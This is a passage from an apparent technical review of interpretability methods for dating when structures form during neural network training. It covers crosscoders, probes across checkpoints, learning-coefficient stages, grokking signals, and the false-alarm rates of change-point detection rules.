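A crosscoder can also work from saved weights instead of activations. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a model's output weights, which contain one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final activations. The crosscoder takes a token's rows from 32 checkpoints, turns them into one shared code, and rebuilds each row with that checkpoint's decoder. It covers every token, including those a sample of text might miss. Its features are groups of tokens whose rows change together, so they describe how the model expresses its predictions, not what it detects in a text.

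To find when the output weights reorganised, He and colleagues combined six measures of change into one score. As a control, they shifted each measure in time independently, which keeps its peaks but breaks any alignment with the others. In three Pythia models, the score was highest between steps 512 and 1,600 and exceeded the control. In OLMo-2-7B, it peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but such a peak could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.12). Probes trained directly on the rows support the early date for Pythia. In the smallest model, they could decode all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000.

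Other results depended heavily on the choice of checkpoints. In Pythia's one-billion-parameter model, 24 percent of the features peaked early and then decayed. That share fell to 0.02 percent when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256.

Pythia's learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, during the period of reorganisation and shortly after most of Ge and colleagues' features begin to form, so the schedule could have caused the change. To test this for the output weights, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters. Reaching the full learning rate in half the time did not change the median step at which features peaked. Raising the learning rate of the output weights alone moved the median peak earlier, from step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate to step 64 at the normal rate and step 32 at four times the normal rate. The final losses differed by at most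 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, but the experiment shows that features can form at different times in models that end up about equally good.

Output weights that learn slowly can also hide what the rest of the network has learned. At step 512 of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe on the final activations could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Judging by the model's verb choices would therefore give too late a date for when it learned to distinguish singular from plural subjects.

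### From a feature to a mechanism

A new feature shows that the network represents something it did not represent before, or represents it more strongly, but not how the network computes it. A feature for repeated text, for example, could get its information from induction heads or from some other part of the network. If removing the feature changes the model's predictions, later layers use that information, but what produces it is still unknown. To find out, researchers would have to trace which heads write the feature into the layer and check that ablating them makes it disappear. *Crosscoding Through Time* proposes following whole circuits through training as a next step.

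Crosscoders trained on activations can also find only features that are active on the chosen text. Rare features are easy to miss even when the text activates them. Stecher and colleagues ignored any feature active on fewer than 100 of the 20,000 tokens in their sample (0.5 percent). Adding text that activates a rare feature would help, but researchers would have to know in advance what they were looking for.

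## What can probes trained on each checkpoint date?

Researchers using probes start with a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and look for it at each checkpoint. With autoencoders and crosscoders, they find features first and then work out what the features mean. A probe can detect a property too rare for a crosscoder to pick up, but only if researchers think to look for it and can label enough examples.

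### A new probe for every checkpoint

The researcher collects a set of inputs, labels each one with the property and runs every checkpoint on them. For each checkpoint and layer, the researcher trains a new probe on some of the inputs and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear. For a yes-or-no property and a vector of activations h,

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training the probe sets the weights w and the offset b but leaves the network unchanged. Plotting each probe's test accuracy against its checkpoint's training step shows when the property became linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict it.

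Training a new probe on each checkpoint takes more work than reusing one, but a reused probe fails if the network merely moves the information. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations are (1, 0) for plural nouns and (−1, 0) for singular ones. At a later checkpoint, they are (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe that reads the first neuron falls from perfect accuracy to chance, while a new probe learns to read the second neuron and is perfectly accurate. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues followed in Pythia rotated this way around step 1,000.

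Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared the two kinds of probe on a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model while reinforcement learning trained it to write code. They used a memory task in which the model reads a list pairing names with words, then some filler text, and has to give the word paired with one of the names. Accuracy fell from 86.4 to 71.4 percent for a probe fixed at the start, but only to 79.2 percent for probes retrained at each checkpoint.

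Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing the retrained probe's drop of 7.2 points to lost information and the fixed probe's further drop of 7.8 points to rotation. A retrained linear probe also gets worse if the information survives in a form that no weighted sum can read. Fixed probes are still useful for testing whether a monitor built on an earlier checkpoint continues to work.

### Grammar and facts in RoBERTa

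In an early study of this kind, *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that learns to fill in missing words, and saved about 62 checkpoints over one million updates. Linear probes for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, made 97 percent of their improvement within the first 20 percent of the updates. The model learned factual and commonsense knowledge more slowly and less steadily, and on most of those tests it needed more than half of training to reach 97 percent of its best score. It never learned many of the reasoning tasks, such as comparing the sizes of objects, where it did no better than guessing.

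The tests of factual knowledge asked the model to fill in a blank, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, instead of training a probe. An answer counted only if the correct word was the model's top prediction. A probe might have found the same facts in the activations much earlier. But this difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole delay, because the model learned grammar fairly early even on a test without a probe. When it had to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, it reached the 97 percent mark after 36 percent of training.

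The 97 percent mark is ambiguous because Liu and colleagues describe it both as a share of the improvement and as a share of the best score. If a score rises from 80 to 90, 97 percent of the best score is 87.3, which represents only 73 percent of the improvement. The second definition therefore gives earlier dates to properties that are easy to decode from the start.

The order was the same when Liu and colleagues trained the model only on encyclopedia articles, news or stories, although the type of text strongly affected how many facts it learned. *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?* (Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina, 2022) also found that two other language models, MultiBERT and T5, acquired linguistic information early in training.

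### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself and never trains on human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to test whether it still learns concepts that human players use. They took some concepts, such as king safety, from the formulas of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and defined 116 others, such as whether a piece is pinned. They probed every checkpoint on the same positions from human games, so the labels also stayed the same as AlphaZero improved.

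For concepts with numerical values, they scored each probe by

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A useless probe scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. McGrath and colleagues plotted these scores for all 20 blocks of layers across a million training steps.

The probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position before step 16,000. From step 64,000, r² was above 0.75 after ten blocks, and it levelled off around step 128,000. Many other concepts started to become decodable around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. The learning rate stayed constant until step 100,000, so a change in learning rate can't explain the changes at step 32,000.

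In well-trained networks, some concepts, including threats to pieces, were easiest to decode in an early block and much harder in later ones. The later blocks may have used the information and then discarded it, or encoded it in a way a linear probe can't read. Someone who probed only the last block could wrongly conclude that the network had never learned these concepts.

The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and were more accurate in later blocks. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search program that AlphaZero uses during games. But they acknowledge that their probes show only correlation. A probe may have learned something that usually accompanies a mating threat, and such concepts are hard to separate by changing the position. For example, if a queen shields its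 king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

An imperfect score can also mean that the network differs systematically from the label. McGrath and colleagues examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 of these cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because the program's search handles them separately, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them.

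### Decodability, loss and accuracy can follow different courses

With an artificial task, researchers can control exactly what there is to learn. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks received only ID numbers for the cities and the answers to the questions, not the coordinates. If a probe can decode a city's position, then the network has built something like a map.

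On a task about angles, the loss first plateaued while the network grouped nearby cities together. A map of the cities then formed as the loss fell, and the probe's r² for the coordinates began to rise shortly before the network's accuracy did. The map was essentially finished after about 15 percent of training, but the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. The probe therefore dates the map but not the later improvement, which may have come from better use of the map.

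Networks with similar probe scores can also have very different representations. Networks trained on different tasks arranged the cities in threads, flat surfaces or separate clusters, yet linear probes could recover the coordinates from most of them. When Park rotated the plots, the arrangements looked very different in directions that the probe did not use. If a network changed from one arrangement to another during training, the probe's score might not change.

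### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

The Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* is the closest case to internal search. In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game and no search program, but its recurrent network updates its internal state three times before each move.

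The researchers guessed that if the agent had a plan, its activations would represent the plan square by square. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could answer with one of four directions or "never". Because "never" was correct for most squares, the researchers used a score that gives all five answers equal weight.

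These probes were too simple to compute a route, since each had 160 weights and read only the 32 activations for its own square. Probes that read the raw board instead did far worse. Adding the neighbouring squares as input improved the raw-board probes a lot but hardly improved the probes on the agent's activations. The agent had therefore already brought information from elsewhere on the board into each square's activations.

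The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, which changes as it learns, so the researchers had to retrain the probes at every checkpoint. They did this every million moves for the first 50 million of the 250 million moves in training. They also tested each checkpoint on 1,000 levels and counted how many more it solved when it had to stand still for the first five steps, which gave it extra computation before it moved. Checkpoints whose plans were easier to decode benefited more from the extra computation, and both the plans and the benefit developed early in training.

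That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because two things that both develop early will correlate even if they are unrelated. An early checkpoint may also move erratically, which makes its future moves harder to predict, so part of the rise in the probes' scores could reflect more regular behaviour. Comparing these scores with those of raw-board probes at every checkpoint would help show how much of the rise this explains.

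At each checkpoint, the researchers also compared the plan that the probes decoded at the beginning of the thinking time with the plan at the end. They checked both plans against the agent's later moves in the same games, so regular behaviour alone can't explain an improvement from the first plan to the second. The agent became able to improve its plan during the thinking time at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra time.

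Other experiments on the fully trained agent support the idea that it searches. The researchers built levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. With short corridors, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time, but with the longest ones it needed three extra steps. One would expect this if the agent extends its plan backwards from the far end of the corridor. Writing part of the right plan into the agent's activations sometimes let it solve similar levels that it always failed without extra time.

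The researchers intervened on the agent's plans only after training had finished, so they dated the start of planning from the probes and the agent's benefit from thinking time. Repeating the interventions at each checkpoint would show when the agent started to follow its plans.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later examined the same type of agent and found that many of its channels, which each hold one number per square, directly represent how likely the agent is to move in a certain direction. Probes are therefore unnecessary for reading the agent's plans, and the earlier probes are unlikely to have constructed those plans themselves. The study also analysed the weights that act on these channels to explain how the agent extends a plan, which is better evidence for a particular kind of search than watching decoded plans grow. The benefit from thinking time was modest,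 with the study citing a 4.7 percent improvement in the share of levels solved.

### When the probe does the work itself

A powerful enough probe can compute a property from activations that contain little more than the raw input. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues replaced their linear probes with small neural networks. The networks scored much higher than the linear probes even on a RoBERTa model with random weights, in some cases almost as high as on any checkpoint. The resulting curve would have been nearly flat and would not have shown when the model learned the property.

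The first checkpoint is usually an untrained network, which makes it a natural control for probing across checkpoints. Any accuracy the probe reaches there comes from the input, the architecture and the probe itself. A probe on the raw input is a useful second control, but it can't replace the untrained network because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, even random layers give the probe many more numbers to work with than the raw input does.

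Another check is to train probes on labels unrelated to the property. Voloshina and colleagues used shuffled labels, and McGrath and colleagues used random numbers. No probe can predict such labels for new inputs, so these controls measure the chance level and can reveal errors in the test procedure, but they don't show how much a probe can memorise. Measuring memorisation requires giving every occurrence of a word the same random label. A probe that has memorised the words' labels can then succeed on new sentences, and its score shows how much memorising alone can achieve.

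*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev et al., 2021) argues that comparisons between networks can be valid even if the probe learns part of the task itself. If the probes have the same capacity and the activations have the same number of dimensions, a difference in accuracy should come from the activations. This is a good reason to trust changes in probe accuracy across checkpoints more than the accuracy at any one checkpoint.

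But the activations can also change in scale, which affects some probes. To keep their probes simple, McGrath and colleagues added a penalty of λ times the total size of the weights. Suppose that a single neuron represents a concept perfectly with strength s, and that the concept has a variance of 1. The best probe then has

r² = 1 − (λ / 2s)², or 0 if s is below λ/2.

With λ = 0.01, the score rises from 0 to 0.99 as s grows from 0.005 to 0.05, even though the neuron represents the concept perfectly at every value of s. Rescaling the activations to the same variance at every checkpoint before training the probes avoids this problem.

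A probe can also succeed by reading the input instead of what the network has computed from it. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this with stories in which objects move between boxes. Their probes decoded an object's original place with 54 to 87 percent accuracy, but its current place with at most 29 percent. Someone who tested the probes only on objects that had not moved could wrongly conclude that the network was tracking them.

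### Easy properties get early dates

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model every 1,000 steps for the first 36,000 steps of training. Each probe had to distinguish two versions of a sentence that differed in one respect. The table shows when the average accuracy over all layers first reached 70 percent, and how well a classifier could do from the words alone, without the network.

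| Difference between the sentences | Accuracy from words alone | Step when probes reached 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probes succeeded earliest on the sentences that were easiest to tell apart by their words. The order could therefore reflect how hard the test sentences were rather than the order in which the model learned to understand them. The dates are also imprecise. For moral meaning in context, different train-test splits gave dates between steps 4,000 and 7,000.

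To check whether the model had learned more than individual words, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth. In one type, the motive for a lie makes it kind or cruel, and in another, a judge frees an innocent or a guilty prisoner. The types share almost no key words. On the fully trained model, the probes reached 85 percent accuracy on the type they had not trained on, compared with 60 percent for a classifier that used only the words. This transfer was absent at the start of training, developed mostly between steps 2,000 and 9,000, and then stayed nearly constant. Accuracy on new types of sentence is therefore a better way to date an abstract property than accuracy on familiar ones.

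Probe accuracy has a ceiling, which can hide later changes. The probe for morally loaded words had reached about 95 percent accuracy by step 4,000. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure what happened afterwards by adding random noise to the activations until accuracy fell below 60 percent. The noise needed dropped from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which seems to show that the representation became more fragile.

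However, noise tolerance also depends on the scale of the activations. If every example lies at a distance m from a linear probe's boundary, accuracy falls to 60 percent when the noise has a standard deviation of about 4m. Doubling all the activations doubles m, so the network tolerates twice as much noise although nothing else has changed. After Reblitz-Richardson corrected for the size of the activations, the decline disappeared. Noise tolerance can still distinguish networks with equal probe accuracy, but in this run it gave little evidence of change after step 4,000.

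### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe can decode a property from a network's activations even if that property doesn't affect what the network does. On Ravulapalli and Chadha's memory task, a probe on the last checkpoint of Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model found the correct word in 95 percent of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with the 17 percent expected from choosing at random among the six words on the list. The model seems to encode the correct word in most of these trials but fail to use it when answering.

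Ravulapalli and Chadha use a small example to show why this conclusion requires care. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, A and B. The logit of A is always 0, and the logit of B is −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The network always chooses A, but anyone can tell from B's logit which answer is right. The information affects the logits, but not enough to change the choice.

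To test whether information is lost between a model's final activations and its output, researchers trained one decoder on those activations and another on the logits of the candidate words. At the end of the model's training, the activation decoder had no detectable advantage on the trials the model got wrong. A gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's therefore doesn't show that information was lost on the way to the output.

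Interventions test more directly whether later layers respond to what the probe detects. At several checkpoints, Ravulapalli and Chadha used directions from the probe to push the activations away from the model's wrong answer and towards another word. The table shows the percentage of errors this corrected in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Step | Push towards the correct word | Push towards the word the probe decodes | Push in a random direction |
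|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 19 | 4 |
| 143,000 | 89 | 64 | 8 |

Between steps 1,000 and 8,000, the model began to respond strongly to a push in the right direction. The probe's own suggestions became more successful later, perhaps because the probe chose the right word more often. The middle column alone would therefore date the change in the model too late. These dates are rough because the researchers also pushed at different layers at different checkpoints.

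Even a successful push shows only that the network can respond to the direction, not that it uses the direction when nobody intervenes. To show that it does, researchers would have to remove the information and check that the model's performance gets worse, as happens when they ablate an induction head.

### Knowing what to look for

Each of these studies tested only properties that the researchers had thought of. Finding features without labels avoids this limitation. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also avoids it, by using AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions and find chess concepts that nobody had defined in advance.

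Choosing which property to probe for is especially hard with planning, because researchers have to guess how the network represents a plan. The Sokoban probes succeeded because the agent stores its plan square by square, in a grid that matches the board. If it had stored the plan as a list of moves, the same probes might have found little, and their flat curves would have looked like evidence that the agent never learned to plan.

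## Do the signals come before, during or after the change, and how often are they false?

Whether a signal is early or late depends on the event it is compared with, and a mechanism that forms gradually involves several events. In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, the heads of the future induction circuit began to share directions in the activations near step 900, but the induction heads' attention pattern and in-context learning began to develop only near step 8,500. A signal at step 7,000 would therefore come about 6,000 steps after the heads began to share directions, but before the induction heads attended to the right tokens. The shared directions appear first, but they could serve as a warning only if heads that begin to share directions nearly always go on to form a circuit.

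### Two methods on the same runs

In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues applied both the learning coefficient and trajectory PCA to their two networks. The table lists the stage boundaries from the coefficient next to the "forms", which are the points where the PCA path turned in all three plots.

| Network | Boundary from the learning coefficient | Form from trajectory PCA | Difference in steps |
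|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 900 | none | |
| | 6,500 | 7,000 | +500 |
| | 8,500 | none | |
| | 17,000 | 17,700 | +700 |
| Regression network | 1,000 | 2,500 | +1,500 |
| | 40,000 | 34,500 | −5,500 |
| | 126,000 | 106,100 | −19,900 |
| | none | 168,900 | |
| | 320,000 | none | |

Trajectory PCA marked two of the four boundaries in the language model and three of the four in the regression network, sometimes earlier than the coefficient and sometimes later. The two matches in the language model are closer than chance would usually produce. About 11 percent of the run's 50,000 steps lie within 700 steps of a boundary, so two forms placed at random would both fall that close about once in 80 tries.

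But the coefficient defined the stages, so the table measures agreement, not accuracy. Hoogland and colleagues counted a form near a boundary as further evidence for it, but kept the three boundaries that had none nearby. They suggest the extra form at step 168,900 may divide the fourth stage in two. It could be a false alarm or a real event that the coefficient missed, and nobody can tell which without a known mechanism at that step.

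The regression network's behaviour gives some independent evidence about the first boundary. During the first stage, the network learned to predict zero, which is the best answer without using the examples. Its predictions were closest to zero slightly after step 1,000, so the coefficient placed the boundary a little early.

In the later version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues found that Hessian statistics revealed only one of the regression network's four boundaries. The curvature began to fall around step 20,000, while the coefficient was still rising, and began to rise again around step 120,000. The three missed boundaries count against the Hessian only if the coefficient's boundaries are right.

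The dates given by the coefficient depend on the tolerance, which is how close to zero the curve's slope against the logarithm of time must be to count as a plateau. If the coefficient rises by 1 every 10,000 steps, its slope against the natural logarithm of time is 1 at step 10,000 and 10 at step 100,000. With a tolerance of 2, this steady rise could contain a plateau at step 10,000 but not at step 100,000. Smoothing and checkpoint spacing also affect the dates. The first four stages of the language model appeared with all five random seeds, but the procedure split the last stage in three of the five. Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from the split because the estimates are noisy late in training.

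The coefficient can also change without a change in behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained networks to find the shortest path between two points on a grid. In the third phase of training, the estimated coefficient gradually fell in every run, although the network's moves hardly changed. The signal reflected a real change, because the weights were representing the same behaviour differently, but it would be a false alarm if taken as evidence that the agent had acquired a new mechanism.

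### Compression after grokking

Grokking gives a clearer reference date because accuracy on new examples rises sharply. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) used it to date changes in the embedding, the table of weights that turns each input number into a vector. The main experiments trained simple networks without attention on addition and multiplication modulo 59, and held the overall size of the weights at a different level in each setting. Truong counts a network as having grokked when its accuracy on new examples passes 90 percent. Training continued long after that point, to 200,000 steps.

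In the settings where the embedding later compressed, its effective rank at the grokking step was three to five times its final value. Truong counted compression as complete once the rank had made 90 percent of its fall after grokking. The median delay from grokking to this point was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. With an 80 percent threshold, the delays were 11,500 and 10,500 steps. These delays are measured to the end of compression, which may have begun much earlier.

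A single checkpoint at the transition can therefore be badly misleading. In two neighbouring settings, the effective rank was 46 and 48 at grokking, but after long training it was 42 in one and 12 in the other. Even a late checkpoint may not show the final state. In some runs without a fixed weight size, the rank settled near 22 after grokking, then dropped to about 4 much later, as the overall size of the weights doubled.

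The delay also depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, 87 percent of the total compression was complete by the grokking step. When Truong added only layer normalisation, the share fell to 25 percent. An alarm set to go off halfway through compression would therefore come before grokking in the first transformer and after it in the second. This comparison used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. A control that shared only layer normalisation's insensitivity to the scale of inputs compressed early, which ruled out Truong's guess that this insensitivity causes the delay.

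### Fourier structure before grokking

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, studied a quantity that usually changed before grokking. Networks that learn modular arithmetic often represent numbers as waves. Sivasankar trained small transformers on multiplication modulo a prime and averaged each hidden unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer. Plotted against the answers, these averages form a curve, and a Fourier transform finds its strongest frequency. The measure then scores how many units agree:

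score = (share of units with the most common frequency − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R),

where R is the number of possible frequencies. The score is 1 if all units share one frequency and 0 if they are spread evenly. Sivasankar dated the structure to the first checkpoint where the score reached 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps.

The waves are easy to see only if the answers are in the right order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. In this list, multiplying two numbers means adding their positions. For example, 2 is in position 2 and 6 is in position 3. Their product, 12, equals 5 modulo 7, and 5 is in position 5. Sivasankar calculated the score with the answers in this order and again in numerical order, using the same activations.

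| Prime | Powers order: signal before grokking | Average lead (steps) | Numerical order: signal before grokking | Average lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 19 of 20 runs | 1,960 | 1 of 18 runs | −2,311 |
| 97 | 17 of 19 runs | 1,237 | 1 of 11 runs | −1,327 |
| 113 | 13 of 20 runs | 405 | 0 of 18 runs | −2,306 |

A negative lead means that the signal came after grokking, and the figures leave out runs in which it never came. Changing only the order of a list turned an early signal into a late one. A fixed threshold somewhat favors the powers order, because even untrained networks score higher in it. But the signal from the powers order still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs for each prime when both scores had to rise by the same amount above their untrained levels.

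If a signal appears before grokking, that is only weak evidence that it detected the mechanism responsible. Of the 180 networks Sivasankar trained on this and related tasks, 179 grokked, and all 179 had memorised the training examples first. On average, memorisation preceded grokking by more than the Fourier signal did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking, whether or not it is related to generalisation.

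The correlation between when the signal appeared and when the run grokked was also only 0.18, whereas one would expect a stronger correlation if the signal tracked the mechanism closely. Sivasankar has withdrawn the claims, made in an earlier version, that this structure causes and predicts grokking.

### Rules that turn a curve into an alarm

Researchers often find transitions by looking at a curve, which makes it hard to say how many they would have found in a curve without any. A change-point rule replaces this judgement with a calculation. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. At each checkpoint, let v be the latest change in the signal, minus its usual change and divided by its usual variability. The rule for detecting a rise is

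S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + v(t) − 0.5),

with an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. A second sum with the sign of v reversed detects falls. Subtracting 0.5 each time lets small fluctuations die away, while repeated changes in one direction add up.

Suppose v is 0.2, −0.3, 0.4, 1.5, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.4 at seven checkpoints. The sum stays at 0 for the first three and then climbs to 1.0, 1.7, 3.0 and 3.9. With a threshold of 3.5, the alarm comes at the seventh checkpoint, although the signal began to rise at the fourth. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

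Other versions of CUSUM are applied after a run has finished. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small language model and tracked its preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in 67 categories. Their version of CUSUM splits each curve where the average after the split differs most from the average before it. They also used ruptures, a software library that divides a curve into segments that are as uniform as possible. In nine categories, the model came to prefer the grammatical sentences only late in training. For these, the average change point was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with ruptures. For one type of question, the change point was earlier with CUSUM, at step 350, than with ruptures, at step 9,750.

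Part of the disagreement probably comes from the CUSUM formula. If a curve rises steadily, the difference between the averages before and after the split is the same wherever the split falls. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, it is always 3, so the date depends on random noise. Noise also makes the formula more likely to pick splits near the ends, where one of the averages comes from only a few checkpoints. Many of the CUSUM dates were near the start or end of the run. Such a rule will return a date for any curve, including one without a transition.

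### A test with known answers

To measure how often alarms are right, researchers need runs in which they know when the change happened. For this purpose, Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, generated artificial images from three known factors, two for shape and one for intensity. Kakati trained vision encoders, networks that turn images into features, on these images without labels, and used linear probes to measure how well the features encoded the factors at each checkpoint. In nine of ten runs with the standard settings, probe accuracy rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak.

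This change was a loss of quality rather than the formation of a new mechanism, so the error rates may not apply to new mechanisms. But researchers also use several of these signals to look for new structure, and most of them kept improving as quality declined. The training loss kept falling and effective rank rose. Eight of the eleven signals looked better for the declining runs than for similar runs that did not decline.

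Kakati then applied CUSUM and two related rules to these signals. The thresholds were 10 percent above the highest value reached in any control run. The control runs used a different distribution of images and had no declines. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the start of a decline. The three best combinations of signal and rule each caught only 9 of 26 declines, and they also gave false alarms in the 13 runs without a decline. The combination that used local dimension gave false alarms in six or seven of those runs, and the one that used the rate of spectral decay did so in five. The third used a term in the loss that pushes the network's outputs towards a normal distribution, and it gave false alarms in only two.

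These three also performed best among more than 150 combinations of signal, rule and threshold procedure, so their results are partly luck. An alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely about one time in nine in a 300-epoch run with a checkpoint every ten epochs, but nearly one time in four in the runs that Kakati cut short at 150 epochs. Six of the nine declines that the loss term detected were in these shorter runs.

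One signal did far better, and Kakati had included it by mistake. It compared groups of images that shared an intensity but had newly drawn shapes. Used with CUSUM, it detected at least 23 of the 26 declines and gave at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. But constructing these groups requires knowing the factors that generated the images and changing one while holding another fixed. The prefix-matching score has the same advantage in detecting induction heads. The signal also rose during the decline, although a rise is usually interpreted as an improvement.

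In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested alarms for a gain in ability. They recorded the probabilities that small transformers gave to the correct answers of 100 training examples, and fitted a simple linear model to how the distribution of these probabilities changed over short periods. An alarm went off when the linear model's error stayed above ten times its baseline for two periods in a row. The test set contained five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't.

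| Rule | Alarms in runs that grokked | Alarms in runs that didn't | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% |

With the middle rule, the correct alarms came a median of 1,068 steps before grokking, but with so few runs the uncertainty range is 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected no runs. The error was still informative, since it ranked a run that grokked above one that didn't in about 93 percent of pairs, but it was hard to choose a threshold that would also work on new runs.

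### How many alarms would be real?

More than a quarter of the runs in that test grokked. In ordinary training, new mechanisms may be much rarer, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 1 in 50 intervals between checkpoints contains a new mechanism, and a method detects 80 percent of these but also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the other intervals. Among 1,000 intervals, the method would detect 16 of the 20 that contain a mechanism and raise 98 false alarms in the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, would be real.

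In general, if p is the share of intervals with a mechanism, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

Lowering the false-alarm rate would increase the share of alarms that are real more than raising sensitivity would. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10 to 1 percent, 62 percent of alarms would be real, compared with only 17 percent if it stayed at 10 percent and sensitivity were perfect. With the rates of Wang and colleagues' middle rule, 80 percent sensitivity and 50 percent false alarms, about 3 percent would be real. This last figure is only an illustration, because those rates apply to whole runs, not single intervals.

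Nobody knows the real value of p, because there is no complete list of the mechanisms in a language model. The value of p also varies over training. If one interval in five contained a new mechanism, as might be true early in training, two thirds of the alarms in the original example would be real.

Combining two methods can help only if they make different mistakes. If both have the original error rates and their errors are independent, both flag 64 percent of the mechanisms and 1 percent of the other intervals, so 57 percent of their joint alarms are real. But methods that analyse the same checkpoints can react to the same disturbance, such as a change in the learning rate. If half of one method's false alarms coincide with false alarms from the other, only 21 percent of the joint alarms are real. Agreement between the learning coefficient and trajectory PCA is therefore weaker evidence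 than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Validating a signal

Induction heads are a good test for a new signal because researchers can date their formation without it. Before looking at the results, researchers should define this date, for example as the first checkpoint at which removing the heads damages in-context learning half as much as it does at the end of training. They should also fix the smoothing, the threshold and how close to the date an alarm has to be to count as correct. Otherwise they can try many combinations and report the best. Patterns found in small experiments can also disappear with more data. Truong at first found a correlation of 0.95 between the size of the weights and the date of compression for addition, but it fell to 0.29 when the experiment grew to nine settings.

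The threshold should come from control runs. For induction heads, the control can be a one-layer model. A closer control is a pair of models like those of Şahin and colleagues, one trained with copied tokens excluded from the loss and the other with random tokens excluded. Scoring untrained networks can establish how high the score is before any learning. In one of Sivasankar's tasks, the top 5 percent of untrained networks scored above 0.40, compared with 0.08 for random noise, so a threshold based on noise would have been far too low.

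A few control runs cannot establish a low false-alarm rate. If 13 independent runs produce no alarms, the true rate per run could still be as high as 21 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10 percent takes 29 runs without an alarm.

The runs that do form induction heads should use several seeds. For each run, researchers should report the gap between the alarm and the reference date, or report that the alarm never came, because an average lead leaves out runs without an alarm. For the prime 97, Sivasankar's signal in numerical order never appeared in 9 of 20 runs. It also helps to vary something that changes when the heads form, such as the batch size. If the signal responds to the heads rather than to the learning-rate schedule, it should shift with them.

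Finally, researchers should remove the supposed mechanism at checkpoints before and after the signal appears. Removal should do little damage before the signal and a lot afterwards, more than removing random components of the same size. If several heads do overlapping work, researchers have to remove them together. Removal can also show that a signal comes from a less important part of the network. In an earlier experiment on modular addition, removing the layer that Sivasankar's measure uses lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88 points.

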